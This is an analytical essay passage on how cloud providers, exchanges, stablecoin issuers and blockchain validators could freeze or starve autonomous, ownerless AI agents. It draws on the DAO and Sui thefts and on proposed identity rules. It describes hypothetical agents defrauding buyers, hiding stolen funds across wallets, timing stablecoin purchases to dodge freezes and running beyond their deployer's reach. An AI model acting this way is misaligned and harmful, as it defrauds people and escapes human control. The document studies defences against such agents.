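In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. Investors had put about 14% of all ether into the fund. The thief moved out 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, but the fund's code kept the thief from spending it for several weeks. Ethereum's developers used the time to write new software that would move the ether to a refund contract. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% supported the change, but the voters held only around a twentieth of all ether.

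Most of the network switched to the new software on 20 July. A minority refused because they thought the whole point of a blockchain was that nobody could make such a change. They kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the thief still had the coins. A rule change that splits a blockchain in this way is called a hard fork.

The validators of Sui, a newer blockchain, acted much faster. On 22 May 2025 a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, the largest trading system on Sui. The thief moved roughly $60 million to Ethereum, but within hours the validators began to ignore transactions from the wallets that held the rest. A transaction on Sui needs approval from validators holding more than two-thirds of the network's staked coins, so validators with just over a third can block it. On Ethereum, one willing builder and one willing proposer are usually enough to record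 a transaction.

A week later, voters representing about 90% of Sui's stake approved a software change that moved the frozen coins to a wallet under shared control without the thief's signature. Cetus could then return them to its users.

Agreement was possible in both cases because everyone could see which coins the thief had taken, the coins stayed in place long enough for people to act, and the losses were large enough to threaten confidence in the whole network. It also helped that Ethereum in 2016 had a small community that listened to a few developers, and that Sui had only a little over a hundred validators.

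Such agreement has been rare since. In 2017 a user accidentally disabled some shared code and locked up more than 500,000 ether belonging to other people. No one had stolen the ether, and its owners were easy to identify, but a proposal to restore it failed the following year. Many people feared that each rescue would make the next one harder to refuse, and that governments would start asking for rescues too.

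An agent's victims would find it harder to get help than the victims of either theft. The Leeds buyers lost £300,000, less than a hundredth of what the thief took from The DAO. The agent also mixes the money it took dishonestly with four months of honest profits, and it can spread the total over many wallets while people argue. Even a successful vote would take only the agent's money, and the AI model would keep running until the next computing bill came due.

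### Making an agent unprofitable

Intermediaries can end an agent even if some of them still serve it. As Hyperdimensional points out, AI agents are unusual among computer programs because each copy is expensive to run, and that cost is the only natural limit on how far they can multiply. Anything that raises the price of what an agent needs therefore makes it harder for the agent to keep running and multiply.

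The hypothetical agent described earlier earns $40 a day and spends $38, including $8 on cloud computing. If the cheapest providers refuse unidentified customers and the agent has to pay $12 elsewhere, its costs rise to $42, so it loses $2 a day and a $100 reserve lasts 50 days. If refusals also add $3 a day to the cost of the AI model, the reserve lasts only 20 days. If exchanges turn the agent away and it has to sell its coins privately at a 10% discount, it loses $4 a day in income, the same amount as the increase in its computing costs.

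Cheaper AI may offset the extra $4 a day the agent pays for computing. A 20% fall in the price of running its model would save it $4.40 a day, so intermediaries would have to keep adding pressure as prices fall. Higher costs also have little effect on the fraudulent agent, which takes in $400 a day and could pay up to $370 a day for computing before it lost money.

Freezing works better against a rich agent. If the fraudulent agent keeps $50,000 in a stablecoin, the issuer can make all of it unusable with one transaction. An agent that expects this will buy stablecoins only when it needs to pay a bill.

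Qu and colleagues suggest that providers could hinder self-sovereign agents by watching for unusual patterns of automated purchasing, charging more for fully automated access, or requiring a human to confirm sensitive transactions. They argue that such central control affects how common these agents are, not whether they exist. The method does have that limit, but reducing the number of agents could still reduce the harm they do to people.

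### Identification rules for computing providers

A computing provider can refuse a dangerous customer more easily if it knows who its customers are. Banks have to verify their customers' identities, but the United States still has no general rule that makes cloud companies do the same.

The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule for cloud companies in January 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Who I(aa)S Your Foreign Customer?* (2024), a law firm's guide, traces the proposal to a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and a 2023 order on AI. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* explains that American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have to identify customers, monitor them and report to the government. The identification duty concerns foreign customers, so it would cover the engineer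 in Leeds, but a deployer in Ohio would only have to show that they were American.

*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the rule as not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that, at the end of 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call for a similar government requirement that cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour.

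A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced AI chips that they know will go to a data centre providing large amounts of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An agent that rents one or two machines uses far too little computing for the rule to apply, wherever its deployer lives.

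The rule may still lead to wider checks. EconoTimes' *Bitdeer AI Cloud Restricts Access Under U.S. Export Rules* (2026) reports that the company blocked internet addresses in the embargoed countries and tightened identity checks for all its customers. A provider that has to determine whether some customers are Chinese companies may find it simplest to ask everyone.

Decentralized compute networks are the obvious gap, because software matches customers with thousands of separate machine owners and it isn't clear who would have to check the customers. A law could require whoever runs the ordering website to do it, but an agent may be able to bypass the website and use the smart contracts directly.

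### Building limits into the network

Hu and Rong argue that limits on agents should be built into the network. A concrete barrier between traffic lanes keeps drivers in their lane even if they have never read the traffic laws. Similarly, a network could block any transaction that failed a required check, and nobody would need to find the agent's deployer or persuade anyone to obey. Lawmakers would deal with the relatively few people who design networks and sealed chips, because they are easier to identify than anonymous deployers.

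They illustrate the idea with ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard for agents that sell their work. The customer's payment goes into a smart contract, which releases it only after an evaluator confirms that the agent did the job. The designer can add other conditions, such as a minimum reputation score, and the contract rejects any agent that doesn't meet them.

ERC-8183 would protect customers from an agent that takes their money and delivers nothing, but it would not protect the Leeds buyers or a burned factory worker, because they never hired the agent. An evaluator might also confirm that an agent completed a job correctly even though the job was harmful. Hu and Rong accept that such standards govern only agents that use them and that agents may move to more permissive blockchains. To cover every agent, a limit would have to apply to all transactions on a network, and the network's operators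 would need a way to recognise which came from agents.

That much power over other people's transactions needs justification. Hu and Rong set four conditions:

- **Legitimacy:** People with proper authority must have approved the limits. A vote of token holders is a weak substitute, because it favours the rich and leaves out everyone without tokens.
- **Contestability:** People must be able to challenge the limits and change them, for example through an upgrade process or an expiry date.
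- **Transparency:** The designers must explain in ordinary language what the limits do and what they sacrifice, as well as publishing the code.
- **Non-domination:** No designer, wealthy token holder or operator may be able to use the limits arbitrarily against others.

Sui's response to the Cetus theft met these conditions only in part. The vote was public, and the software change applied only to that theft. But the validators froze the coins before the vote, and people without a stake in the network could not vote. The freeze also showed that a small group could freeze any other wallet. Few people minded when the target was a thief, but that is weak evidence that the same power would be safe in a political dispute.

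Letting people contest a limit also conflicts with the reason for building it into a network. Operators who can change a limit after a fair hearing can also remove it under pressure from people who profit from dangerous agents, but if nobody can change it, any mistake becomes permanent. An expiry date is a reasonable compromise because the operators then have to renew the limit deliberately.

### Innocent users, moving abroad and private judges

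Broad refusals hurt people who have done nothing wrong. After the sanctions on Tornado Cash began, its lawful users found it harder to withdraw their own money. Somebody soon sent small amounts of ether through the mixer to celebrities' wallets, and the celebrities could not refuse it. Some trading websites blocked wallets that had received such payments.

Automated screening would make similar mistakes with agents. Suppose one agent in a thousand is harmful, and a test catches 95% of harmful agents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Among 100,000 agents, it would flag 95 harmful agents and 999 harmless ones. If a service refused every flagged agent, more than nine in ten refusals would be wrong. A flag alone is therefore a poor reason to close an account, though it is a good reason to look more closely.

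Cristodaro and colleagues suggest targeting particular addresses instead of a whole service. Intermediaries could also limit their refusals to the most dangerous transactions. Hyperdimensional, for example, proposes restrictions on ownerless agents buying property or controlling physical equipment such as bulldozers.

The Tornado Cash evidence suggests that moving to countries with weaker rules would be harder for agents than critics expect. Use also fell sharply on the two blockchains with weaker ties to the United States. Cristodaro and colleagues think this happened partly because the same wallet programs, with the same blocking features, serve all three blockchains.

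A determined business can still move its operations elsewhere. The United States sanctioned Garantex, a Russian cryptocurrency exchange, in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three more years. In March 2025, the issuer of the stablecoin Tether froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets, Garantex suspended its services, and police in several countries seized its websites. The freeze halted the exchange in a day, which sanctions alone had not done, but former staff and customers soon reappeared at a new exchange called Grinex.

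The most serious objection is that private companies end up judging which agents are harmful. A company may face a penalty for serving a harmful agent but usually loses only a customer by refusing a harmless one, so it has a reason to refuse whenever it is in doubt. The agent's user may never learn why the company refused.

Someone who asks an English court to freeze another person's money normally has to promise to pay for any loss the order causes if it turns out to be wrong. A law on agents could adapt this rule by letting an intermediary freeze an agent's assets on strong evidence for, say, three days. The intermediary would then have to lift the freeze unless a court approved it. Anyone with a claim to the money could appear at the hearing, and victims of a wrongful freeze could claim compensation. An anonymous owner might have to reveal their identity to get the money back, although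 a lawyer could present some arguments without naming them.

### Intermediaries in the four cases

In case A, the deployer can stop the agent, so intermediaries matter mainly before the deployer responds. That can take days, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. A computing provider or website that notices an attack can cut the agent off from its service without knowing who is responsible.

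Intermediaries can do the most good in case B, where the deployer wants to help but has no stop key. The Leeds engineer can tell the buyers which wallet the agent started with, which networks it rents machines from and which model it was using. With that information, the buyers could ask a court to freeze any coins that reach an exchange, and machine owners could stop hosting the agent. The agent might replace what it lost, but each replacement would take time and money. Laws should therefore reward deployers who report an agent quickly, even if they remain liable for releasing it.

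The same orders are available in case C, but investigators have to work out the agent's habits from public blockchain records. The exchange may know a customer's name, which could lead to the deployer. Even if the name belongs to somebody who sold their identity, a freeze can still recover money for the victims. These orders are the only mechanism in case C that can both pay victims and hinder the agent without the deployer's cooperation. They work only while the agent needs intermediaries that obey the courts.

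In case D, only the operators of a blockchain could act. They could ignore the agent's transactions or vote to take its money, as Sui's validators did to the thief. Ethereum's validators are unlikely to do this unless the loss is enormous, and the owners of machines on a decentralized network may never learn which sealed program belongs to the agent.
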